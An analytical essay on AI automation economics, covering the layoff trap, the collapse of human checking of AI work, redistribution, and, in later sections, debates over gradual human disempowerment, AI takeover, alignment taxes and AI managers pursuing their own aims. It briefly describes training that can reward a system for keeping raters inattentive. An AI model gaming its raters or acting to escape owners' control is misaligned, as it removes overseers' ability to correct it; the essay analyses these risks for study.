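Retraining does more to narrow the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be in their joint interest. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their pay instead of 30%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 9, mainly because much more automation would then be in the firms' joint interest. If workers recovered all their pay, the gap would disappear, and if they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered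 large and lasting losses.

The firms could also try to agree on a limit. If six of the seven agreed, each of the six would automate 40% of its tasks while the seventh automated 65%. But each member would gain by cheating, and the others could not easily see how much it had automated.

The only policy in the paper that closes the gap completely is a tax on each automated task of

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

The tax equals the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates a task. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the harm they do to others. In the example the tax is 0.30, so automating a task saves a firm only 0.40. The firm loses 0.05 of that in sales, and it stops automating at 35%. If the revenue paid for retraining, displaced workers would recover more of their pay and the government could lower the tax over time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas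 cite a 2022 study by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that reaches a similar result by a different argument. In that study, the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire.

The owners gain from the tax only if they get the money back. Without a rebate, each firm in the example would be 0.044 worse off per task than if nobody had automated. If the government instead gave the revenue to workers in equal payments, and the workers spent half of it on the industry's products, each firm would be 0.009 better off, still less than the 0.016 it gains without any tax. Owners might therefore oppose the tax even if they fully understood the trap.

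Somebody would also have to count the automated tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax officials could use payrolls and records of AI purchases. This might work for an accounting firm that dismisses half its staff, but a new company like Company B has no earlier payroll for comparison. Firms might also move their AI work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

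### How much depends on the assumptions

Several extensions of the model leave the gap in place or widen it. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals, but because they all do so, none gains market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect. If wages fall as people lose their jobs, AI saves less money and firms automate less. However, the gap disappears only when wages are close to the price of AI, so workers would gain little.

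Free entry prevents excessive automation only in special cases. When every task is equally easy to automate, an industry can settle at a size where no firm automates, because one more entrant would start a race to automate that would make entry unprofitable. When some tasks are harder to automate than others, enough firms entered to start the race in over 94% of the cases that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculated.

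A more serious limitation is that the basic model fixes output. When workers have less to spend, the price falls until firms have sold everything they make. The industry's "lost demand" therefore lowers prices for its remaining customers, and total consumption of goods doesn't fall. The model counts wages and profits in money but leaves out the benefit of lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the model understates the gains when AI is more productive than people. The omission also makes restraint look too attractive. In the example, a planner who gave workers' income half as much weight as profits would ban automation altogether.

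The economist Brian Albrecht also relies mainly on falling prices in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, his response to a Citrini Research scenario in which layoffs lead to more layoffs with "no natural brake". Albrecht says prices are the brake, because when supply grows, prices fall and people buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the Citrini scenario, but this objection doesn't undermine their finding that firms automate further than is good for their joint profit, because prices in their model already fall freely. The objection is more damaging to their claim that everybody loses.

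The model also covers only one industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this understates the harm, because people who lose their jobs spend less on everything. But owners who spend or invest their profits in another industry create sales there. GeekWire's opinion piece *The AI white collar displacement debate* argues that a few very rich people can't consume enough to keep an economy going. This is convincing for goods like restaurant meals, but rich people and their companies can spend almost any amount on data centres. An economy that relied on such investment could avoid a slump while doing less and less for most people, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

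The model has no central bank or government budget. In reality, a central bank could respond to a slump by cutting interest rates, and a government could cut taxes. In the model's terms, extra spending alone would raise profits and leave the gap unchanged, but a policy that got displaced workers into equally well-paid jobs would close it. Such a policy can succeed only if there are jobs that people still do better or more cheaply than AI, so the debate about over-automation depends on whether human work keeps its value. A differently worded abstract of the paper, quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx Keynes and AI*, describes "a transitioning economy". The argument seems most plausible in such an economy, because workers may need years to find new jobs.

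Finally, the firms choose only once, whereas Davidson hopes for cooperation among leaders who deal with one another repeatedly. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that the mathematical results behind such hopes require patient players, no known end to the game and actions that everyone can observe. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms meet these conditions, since rivals can't see a firm's automation rate or undo its investments. Their doubt seems justified for thousands of call centres, but Davidson is thinking of a much smaller group whose members watch one another closely.

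The paper suggests testing the theory by looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people. A new technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for this test, and that the problem may stay too small to detect if people find new work quickly. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute sees little evidence, in the data or in optimistic forecasts of AI's effects, that job displacement will need specially tailored policies.

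Even if the theory is right, it describes a loss of income rather than a path to extinction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn in their introduction of "boundless productivity and zero demand", but in their equations, fully automated firms still sell to displaced workers who have some income and to buyers outside the industry. The harm to firms also depends on them needing human customers. In Alexander's closed loop of steel and mining robots, neither company would lose sales when laid-off workers spent less. The companies would have no shared reason to stop, and a tax equal to the sales they cost each other would be zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add to the case for existential risk only by showing that firms can foresee a bad result, agree that it is bad, and still have no reason to stop on their own.

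### Why firms stop paying people to check AI

A firm can automate a task and still pay somebody to check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect competition to weaken this restraint as well, because automating a task is getting cheaper much faster than checking it. They write the cost of checking as

cost = w × t/S

where w is an expert's pay, t is the time before a mistake comes to light and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether a piece of code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good choice, and is responsible for the decision all that time. Experienced people can judge sooner, though their pay may rise faster than their speed.

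Tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't affordably check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm may use AI for such tasks anyway, because others bear much of the damage if something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues measure this externality as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L

where L is the amount of work AI does, v is the share of it that people can reliably check, and τ here stands for how well the AI is aligned with what people intend, from 0 to 1. Suppose that τ is 0.9, there are 1,000 AI agents, and people can check half of their work. X is then 50. With 10,000 agents and people able to check only a fifth of the work, X is 800. The risk has grown 16-fold although the AI is as well aligned as before.

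Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer. People learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work. The fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations could lead to this shortage, whether AI or remote work caused the fall. Experts may hasten the shortage by recording what they know in a form that companies can use to train AI. Firms could use AI to check AI, but two similar systems may miss the same mistakes, so firms would be less safe than they thought.

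Part of this argument is true by definition. When a check becomes routine enough for a machine, as with an automatic software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it from verification to ordinary work, so whatever verification remains must depend on people. They don't estimate how much will remain, and that amount determines whether firms run short of human checkers or hardly need them.

Even if the firm wants people to check the AI's work, it may have to pay them more to do so carefully as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 working paper. Suppose that reading a contract carefully takes a reviewer $2 worth of effort and always reveals any mistake, and that the firm pays a fixed sum for every contract that turns out to be correct. If AI gets one contract in ten wrong, careful reading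 raises the reviewer's chance of being paid by ten percentage points, so the payment must be at least $20 to make the effort worthwhile. If AI gets one in a thousand wrong, the payment must be at least $2,000.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Under a simple reward for correct work, the necessary payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules might let the payment grow more slowly, but under any rule that depends only on accuracy, it still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that the firm can't fine reviewers. A reviewer who risked losing $2,000 for missing a mistake would have the same reason to read carefully, and doctors and auditors whose clients can sue them are in roughly that position.

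Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes for reviewers to find. If one contract in twenty contains a planted mistake and the reviewer earns $40 for finding it, the firm pays a careful reviewer an average of $2 per contract, which keeps careful reading worthwhile however reliable the AI becomes. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted ones.

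This motivates the reviewer, but the firm may still not want to pay for the review. If AI gets one contract in a thousand wrong and a mistake costs the firm $1,000, checking is worth $1 per contract and costs $2, so the firm saves money by no longer checking. If the mistake also costs the client $5,000, checking is worth $6 per contract to the two together. The firm's decision then depends on whether the client can make it cover the client's loss.

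However, better AI doesn't always push people out. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms facing this paradox may rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or they may delay adopting it or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The last two would slow automation, at least until a competitor found that the failures cost it little enough to accept.

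People who check an AI's work may add little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and others. The AI alone did better than about three quarters of them, but radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight and forgot that these were often based on the same evidence as their own judgments. A hospital with such results would have a weaker medical reason to keep its radiologists.

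Some people expect alignment research to make human checking unnecessary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Developers often train AI on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters have stopped paying attention, this training can reward a system for whatever keeps them inattentive.

### What the restraints of 2026 would change

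The European Union's AI Act is the most direct attempt to keep people in charge of AI that firms would rather run unsupervised. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains, the law requires developers of high-risk systems to let people understand, override and stop them, and requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. The duties for one large group of systems were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It postponed those for another group to August 2028. In February 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to bring evidence about AI in civil cases. Until late 2027, whether a person really oversees a system depends mostly on the firm's contracts.

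Such a law does more to preserve oversight than employment. In the seven-firm example, requiring one overseer at full pay for every 50 automated tasks would add 0.02 to the cost of each, and firms would automate 63% of their tasks instead of 65%. The overseers also might not catch many errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI's help came from trusting it too much.

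Laws that make dismissal expensive directly reduce the incentive to automate. In the layoff model, a compulsory payment to each displaced worker reduces what the firm saves, and the worker spends part of the money on the industry's products. In the example, a payment of about a third of the wage would bring automation down to 35%. Firms would still automate more than their owners would then jointly prefer, but fewer workers would lose their jobs. In practice, firms could avoid the payment by not hiring, which is how the employment gap among young Americans opened. A severance law might even discourage hiring.

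Catalini and colleagues would instead make firms liable for the harm their unchecked AI does to others. Liability would give the firm with the $5,000 mistake a reason to keep its reviewer. It would not protect workers whose only role was to produce the work, and it would protect reviewers only as long as they found mistakes that machines missed.

AI developers have also called for restraint, mostly in how fast they build more capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators probably puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down while its rivals carry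 on.

Anthropic had already dropped a more demanding pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition follows the logic of the layoff trap, in which a firm that holds back alone still suffers from what its rivals do.

At the end of September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Even if all six companies kept to it, an insurance company would still save just as much by using an AI agent instead of a claims clerk.

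Slower development would affect that choice indirectly, by delaying cheaper and more capable AI. This would give workers time to retrain and governments time to pass laws, though firms could still replace people with the systems already on sale. Dasdan thinks an agreement to slow down would be even harder to reach than past treaties on nuclear weapons, because AI has both civilian and military uses, is hard to inspect and costs less to develop. These are his judgements rather than measurements. He gives less weight to one advantage of slowing development, which is that only a few companies currently build the most capable systems, while millions of firms could use them.

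A government could tax the AI services that those few companies sell, and the companies would pass much of the tax on to their customers. That would be easier than counting automated tasks in every office, but it would tax a translator who uses AI to finish three books as heavily as a publisher who uses it to replace the translator.

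## Whether ownership and votes can replace the bargaining power of work

A tax on AI services could support people who no longer earned wages, but only if those people could make their government collect the tax and hand over the money. Workers can back such demands by withholding their labour. If wages collapsed, people would have to rely on their property and votes instead.

### The case that owners would stay in control

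In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that humans as a group would not lose economic power just because they stopped earning wages. If AI systems can't own property, all income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies pushes those wages down. If the wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

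The claim about copies is that competition among them would keep AIs from saving enough to gradually buy up the economy. If an AI lawyer needs $1 of computing an hour and charges $10, anyone can profit by running another copy, so copies multiply until the fee falls to nearly $1. Each AI lawyer then spends almost everything it earns on computing and has almost nothing left to save.

A commenter objected that this reasoning would also make monkeys safe from humans, as long as humans kept reproducing until they could barely feed themselves. Davidson replied that no part of the human economy is set up to serve monkeys, whereas people would hold nearly all the spare money in an AI economy, so firms would keep producing what people wanted. The commenter also pointed out that some companies earn more than their costs for years because of their size or customer network, and reinvest the difference.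 Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to cost. His argument therefore suggests that AI systems are unlikely to become rich from ordinary wages, but a few with a lasting advantage might still do so.

Davidson expects people to have AI advisers that invest for them, much as venture capital funds invest for their clients today, so they would not need to understand the machine economy to invest in it. He thinks this would fail only if the advisers were badly misaligned. But an adviser is of little use to someone with nothing to invest. At a return of 10% a year, a household needs $400,000 in investments to live on $40,000 a year. If an automated economy grew so fast that investments returned 50%, the household would need only $80,000, which is still more than many households have.

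### Who owns capital now

About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. In 2022, 42% held no shares, either directly or through a fund.

Trammell and Patel suggest that if wages disappeared and governments did nothing, the American Gini coefficient for income could rise from 0.42 to about 0.95. Income would then be more unequal than wealth is now, because the rich own so much of the companies that would benefit. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

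In the comments on Davidson's post, someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. This was mostly an unintended result of rules that protect small investors and discourage companies from listing on the stock market. Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025 that private firms held 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

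Davidson answered that the same rules would keep most AI systems out too, so the rules would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest rather than transfer it to AI. The other participant thought AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. Another commenter asked why people with the same access and equally good AI help couldn't keep up, and nobody gave a convincing answer. The restriction is therefore a better reason to expect power to concentrate among some people than to expect all humans to lose control. Governments could also relax it. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for firms to go public and for small savers to pool their money, and some people already own a little of OpenAI through shares in Microsoft.

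### Savings without wages

Living off what one owns would still be riskier than it is now. A worker who earns $50,000 a year and loses $40,000 of savings to fraud has lost less than a year's pay. Someone who lives entirely on $400,000 of investments and loses them cannot earn the money back if nobody will pay for human work.

The participant who answered for Kulveit made this point when Davidson asked why property rights would matter more than they do now, since everyone's savings already depend on state protection. Davidson accepted that people supported by taxes would depend more on the state, but he expected many to live on their own capital. Those people would need courts and police to protect their only source of income, though, and could no longer pressure the government by going on strike. Insurance could cover an individual's loss, but not a government's confiscation of everyone's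 savings.

Kulveit pointed out that existing funds might also miss the new kinds of capital that rapid change creates. AI advisers might find those assets but could not buy shares that nobody was selling.

### Whether a title is worth anything without power

Kulveit gives the British crown as an example of an owner who lost control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices dating back to about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say over them. Kulveit suggests that people might likewise receive income on paper from an AI economy whose decisions they no longer influence.

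Another participant objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. After the French executed Louis XVI, later British kings gave up most of their remaining powers when Parliament asked. By this analogy, AI systems would seize some countries by force while others surrendered, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

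The objection makes the crown a weaker example of slow and peaceful decline, but it does little to reassure owners. Kings had the title, the palaces and the right to command, and still lost to opponents who could raise armies. Shares would give their owners just as little protection against whoever controlled an automated army, whether a general, a president or an AI system.

The participant who raised the objection also thought persuasion had played a smaller part. The French court read Voltaire even though he mocked it, because few royalists wrote as well. AI could produce equally witty material for every side. If supporters of human control paid for only 1% of what people read and watched, that might be enough to compete for attention. This is plausible if people can choose what they see, but less so if one company's software chooses for them.

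### When land and energy become scarce

Owners would also need the right kind of property. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain why in a 2018 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Their model can be written as

Y = F(H + M, K, R)

where Y is output, H is human labour, M is machine labour, K is other capital and R is land and other resources that nobody can make more of. Machines and people do the same work, so the model adds them together.

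As long as land and energy are plentiful, firms can keep building machines and the capital they use. Output grows very fast, while wages stay flat and their share of income shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Stiglitz consider this harmless to workers who care only about how much they can buy.

Eventually the growing number of machines needs more land and energy than anyone can supply, so the prices of both rise and their owners gain. In slides from 2021, Korinek adds that wages can then fall below what a person needs to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a "Malthusian destiny", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until food runs short, though here the growing population would be largely machines.

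Higher prices for food and heating would hurt people without property first, as in the earlier example of the field and the solar panels. The rents landowners collect would rise about as fast as their bills, but shares in a software company might not protect their owners this way.

Korinek and Stiglitz think that under plausible conditions a government could compensate everyone who loses. The owners' gains would be a windfall, and taxing a windfall does not discourage anyone from working or investing. For example, if solar panels make a landlord's field worth ten times as much, the landlord did nothing to cause the increase and can't move the field abroad to avoid the tax.

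However, a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn. Trammell and Patel put those earnings at about 5% of the world's income at most, and see few signs of that share rising soon. If the economy grew tenfold and a tax took the whole 5%, equal payments to everyone would come to half of today's average income. That might be enough to live on while resources stayed cheap. If they became scarce, living costs would rise, but so would the revenue. A tax on land is therefore one of the better protections against absolute disempowerment, as long as the state keeps collecting it for its citizens' benefit.

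### What oil states show about governments that don't need taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership and votes could replace the bargaining power of work. Their main comparison is with states funded by oil, so their argument depends partly on whether oil income weakens democracy.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even when he allowed for differences in income. But such a comparison can make a difference that predates oil look like an effect of it. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy when prospectors found oil there.

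Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore tracked individual countries over time in a 2011 study. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit. From then on, they argued, oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

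Even if Andersen and Ross are right that oil helps dictators stay in power, that doesn't show that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway gave all adults the vote by 1913, found its first large oil field in 1969 and remains one of the world's most secure democracies. Its history suggests that good institutions can survive a large influx of money if they are established beforehand. Norway is a less helpful example for a world without paid work, because it still taxes wages and needs nurses, engineers and soldiers.

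The dispute also suggests that it matters who receives the profits from AI. If oil became damaging once governments kept the money, a state that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens would resemble the oil states of the 1970s more than a state that left the profits with shareholders would. This supports the warning by Kulveit and colleagues that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. Leaving the profits with shareholders would avoid that danger, but it would mean accepting concentrated power.

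### Why elites extended the vote

If elites gave ordinary people the vote because they needed or feared them, the vote might be less secure once elites no longer needed or feared them. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise need, citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state that wanted motivated soldiers and educated workers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They add that investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy in South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

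The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that western elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, higher welfare payments would not have been enough, because the rich could have cut them once the threat had passed. The vote gave poorer people a way to defend the payments later. In 2014, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found evidence for this view. Between 1820 and 1938, European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries.

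In 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico gave a different explanation for why Britain extended the vote in the 19th century. They argued that much of the elite expected to gain, because politicians would have to stop buying the support of a few and start providing services such as clean water, which benefited both rich and poor. On their account, elites can share power without being afraid. But AI would weaken this motive too if the rich could buy clean water, security and health care for themselves.

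These studies explain why people gained the vote, which may differ from why they keep it. In many countries the vote has long outlasted any serious threat of revolution. Pensioners keep it although nobody needs their labour, and they use it to defend their pensions. However, workers have reason to protect pensioners' right to vote because they expect to grow old themselves, and so do the police who would have to shut the polling stations, because their own parents vote. There has never been a state that needed none of its citizens, so history can't show whether the vote would survive in one.

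AI could also give governments less reason to fear their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on them. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people should use their bargaining power while they have it to secure lasting rights, since a promise of future payments would be easy to break.

### Basic income and shared ownership

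*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals for supporting people after wages collapse. A basic income is the simplest, but its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it and whether it keeps up with growth. If average income is $80,000 and grows by 10% a year, a basic income fixed at $20,000 falls from 25% of the average to less than 4% in 20 years. Tying the payment to total income from capital could prevent this, but owners of capital would then have a reason to lobby for a slower increase.

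Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI services to become unimportant in the long run. Software is easy to copy, so they think most income will eventually go to the owners of the computers and robots that run it. A government that wanted a share would have to tax or own the hardware.

Under universal basic capital, each citizen would own part of that hardware through an equal share in a fund that held part of every large company. Growiec and colleagues prefer this to a basic income in some respects, because the payments would grow with the capital stock without a vote in parliament. They think owners would also have less reason to hide their wealth or move it abroad than under a heavy tax.

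The fund would have to be very large to bring inequality back to today's American level, a Gini coefficient of 0.42. Suppose all income comes from capital, and private ownership alone would produce a coefficient of 0.95. A fund holding 20% of all capital would reduce it to 0.76, and reaching 0.42 would take about 56%. A much smaller fund could prevent poverty. If the economy had grown tenfold and the population had stayed the same, a 20% fund would pay everyone twice today's average income.

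Earlier attempts to spread ownership achieved little, as Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* points out. Margaret Thatcher's "people's capitalism" mostly led to the sale of council houses, which would gain little from automation. American employee share schemes also had little effect, which the economist Isabel Sawhill blames on weak tax incentives. Neither approach gave shares to the whole population.

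If people could sell their shares, many would do so in a bad year, and the rich would buy them. Growiec and colleagues therefore want the shares to be non-transferable. Davidson similarly proposes that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly return. He hopes people's incomes would then no longer depend on the state redistributing money every year.

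But people gain little bargaining power from shares they cannot sell. They would gain some if they could vote at company meetings, where millions of small owners might together replace a board. If officials cast those votes for them, the fund would give people an income but leave the power with the officials.

Shared ownership is hardest for countries without leading AI companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country such as Britain whose AI belongs to an American or Chinese owner. The profits leave as licence fees, and foreigners eventually own about 70% of the capital stock, or almost all of it if the AI owner can raise prices as the country comes to depend on the AI. British voters could elect a government that wanted to share the profits, but most of them would be out of its reach. One partial solution, mentioned by Growiec and colleagues, is to make companies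 contribute to a capital fund according to their sales in the country, which are harder to move abroad than profits.

### Companies run by AI

Davidson's argument assumes that the owners are human. He would want a person to own any company run entirely by AI unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. American law gives this some support, since Delaware requires corporate directors to be human. But *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions by algorithm.

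The three scholars propose a new legal form called the algorithmic corporation. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. It could own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. Each action would need a digital certificate, so that a victim could find out which company was responsible and claim damages from its assets. They want the law to eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to work through such companies.

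They accept that these companies might come to control much of the economy, but answer that the gains from automation have to go somewhere and, without the new form, they think, may well go to a few AI developers. With it, governments could tax the companies' assets, and voters could limit the companies' size or keep them out of critical industries. This is a good defence of a public register, because a state can't tax assets it can't find. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that voters would still have that much influence over the state.

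Arbel and colleagues also describe how an AI could gain resources of its own. An owner can normally take the profits or wind the company up. But if the AI managers have their own aims and work better when rewarded, the owner might let them spend some of the company's money on those aims. Competition could then favour owners who paid their AI managers well. Davidson saw no reason why competition would push people to let AI own capital. This could be one, though only for AI whose aims differ from its owner's.

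AI might also end up with no owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses Tyler Cowen's idea that somebody could program an AI to serve them, give up ownership and still enjoy its services tax-free. Untaxed AI would undercut both human workers and taxed AI, so more people would do the same. The article argues that ordinary property law can deal with this by assigning an owner when nobody admits to being one.

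If AI systems did own capital, the usual inequality statistics might not reveal the problem. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among people could fall while AI took a growing share of the economy. If people's share of all income fell from 100% to 5%, but they divided that 5% more equally than before, the Gini coefficient would improve even though nearly all the world's output served other purposes. Governments would have to measure how much AI systems owned as well as how people divided the rest.

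Human votes would be at similar risk if AI systems could vote. In a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), unionised robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do nearly all the work and most of the buying, and humans become a minority of voters. Robots could outnumber human voters quickly because factories can build them much faster than people can raise children. The right to own property would not by itself give AI systems the vote, since companies own property and can't vote in national elections. But a legislature that made robots full legal persons would have to write that limit into the law.

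## Whether aligned AI would keep people in control under competition

Property and votes protect people only if the AI systems that run companies and ministries follow owners and voters. Researchers who think competition alone can end human control expect even obedient AI to help little, because anyone who insists on staying in charge would fall behind. Those who think misaligned AI is the decisive cause expect aligned AI to compete just as hard on behalf of people who still make the final decisions. In the LessWrong debate about gradual disempowerment, Krueger and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt simplified the disagreement to a race between two teams.

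### The race between two teams

Each team in Krueger's model consists of people and AI systems. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same thing, but only if team B's people are sure to stay in charge. The team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in power.

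The prediction follows almost directly from the rules. B's AI has the same aim as A's plus an extra condition, so it can at best match A's and will usually do slightly worse. B is eliminated even if it ends the week with a power of 99 to A's 100.

Greenblatt objected to the rule that only one team survives, and to the instruction B gives. B's people could ask their AI to make them, rather than the team, as powerful as possible. An aligned AI could then build the same factories and do the same research as A's AI, and defer to its people only about how to use the results in the long run. It would also have to keep them alive, which he thinks would take very few resources. B would therefore lose almost nothing, and even if the winner took everything, B would win nearly half the time.

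He then considered what happens if nobody has solved alignment. In his example, B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything between three months ahead and three months behind. B spends a month on alignment work that A skips, and the work has a 50% chance of success. B now wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, so

chance that B wins with aligned AI = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a third of the chance it would have had if alignment were already solved. In the other five cases out of six, either A wins, or B wins with AI it has failed to align. Greenblatt chose the numbers for illustration, but they show he doesn't consider the race safe. He blames the danger on misaligned AI and on A's indifference to keeping control. He thinks the two teams could in principle coordinate if A's people did care.

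### Paying for alignment once or for ever

Greenblatt thought the main disagreement was about how often B has to bear the alignment tax. He expected that bearing it once would achieve a lot, and he took Krueger to expect that B would have to bear it permanently.

To see how much this matters in his example, suppose B's alignment work succeeds and each team's output doubles every year, except that B's doesn't grow in the months it spends on alignment. The left column below uses Greenblatt's range of leads, and the right column assumes the teams start level.

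| | Only one team survives | Both teams survive |
|---|---|---|
| B loses one month, once | B wins 33% of the time | B keeps about 49% of their combined output |
| B loses one month every year | B has no chance if the race lasts three years or more | B's share falls to 36% after ten years and 5% after fifty |

B's people are reasonably safe only if they pay for alignment once and both teams survive. Krueger's weekly contest is less like most markets, where inefficient firms can last for decades, than like an arms race in which the first country to gain a decisive lead can disarm the others. In most markets, a permanent alignment tax would take decades to ruin B, which would give its people time to look for a cheaper way to align their AI.

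Whether the tax is permanent depends partly on what kind of tax it is. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* distinguishes the effort of aligning a model, the delay before a company can release it, and any loss of performance. The effort and delay occur once for each model, but a loss of performance lasts as long as the model is in use. If every new model needed the same work, the effort and delay would also become permanent. They would shrink if an aligned model could align its successor with little work, as Davidson hopes.

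The loss of performance has sometimes been small. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT to follow instructions, the model got worse at some tests of translation and question answering, but a change in the training method removed most of the loss. Alignment training can even raise test scores. *The case for a negative alignment tax* speculates that alignment could generally make AI more capable. If so, Team A would want aligned AI for selfish reasons. This is plausible for the kinds of alignment that customers notice, such as following instructions. A company gains much less from ensuring that its AI would still obey people after ten years of running the business.

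Krueger expects such checks to remain extremely expensive even if the AI happens to be aligned, and he expects people who skip them to win. He also imagines an AI that honestly tells its owners it can build a successor that will make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Owners who are about to lose might accept. If they accepted seven such offers in a row, the chance that their AI was still aligned would fall to about 48%. The AI would have told the truth and followed orders every time, but this alone would not have protected its owners from their own choices.

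Another participant, describing what they took to be Kulveit's position, said alignment would improve slowly, with people checking AI for many decades. An AI might appear perfectly aligned, and its faults might emerge only over a long time. Someone replied that gradual progress can still be fast and might take only months or a few years. In the example, B would keep about 46% of the combined output if it lost a month a year for three years and nothing after that, and both teams survived.

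### Whether AI would obey people or institutions

Greenblatt's argument also assumes that B's people can give their AI orders on their own behalf. Kulveit replied, much as he had to Davidson, that AI would serve institutions, because organisations rather than individuals mostly develop and deploy it. He thinks even chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions as much as they direct them, and get status, money and some power in return.

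Suppose a chief executive wants to keep a factory open for the sake of the town, but closes it because investors would otherwise appoint someone else to close it. An AI running the company for its investors would close the factory too. The chief executive's wishes would have little effect in either case, but a human chief executive can at least resign, delay the closure or speak to a newspaper.

Greenblatt thinks powerful people are too shrewd to give up control of an organisation by putting an AI in charge. Like Davidson, he expects them to ask AI advisers for warnings and to reject any arrangement that would reduce their power. They wouldn't need to coordinate, because each would be protecting their own position. Shareholders, for example, have no reason to want a company that leaves them dead or powerless.

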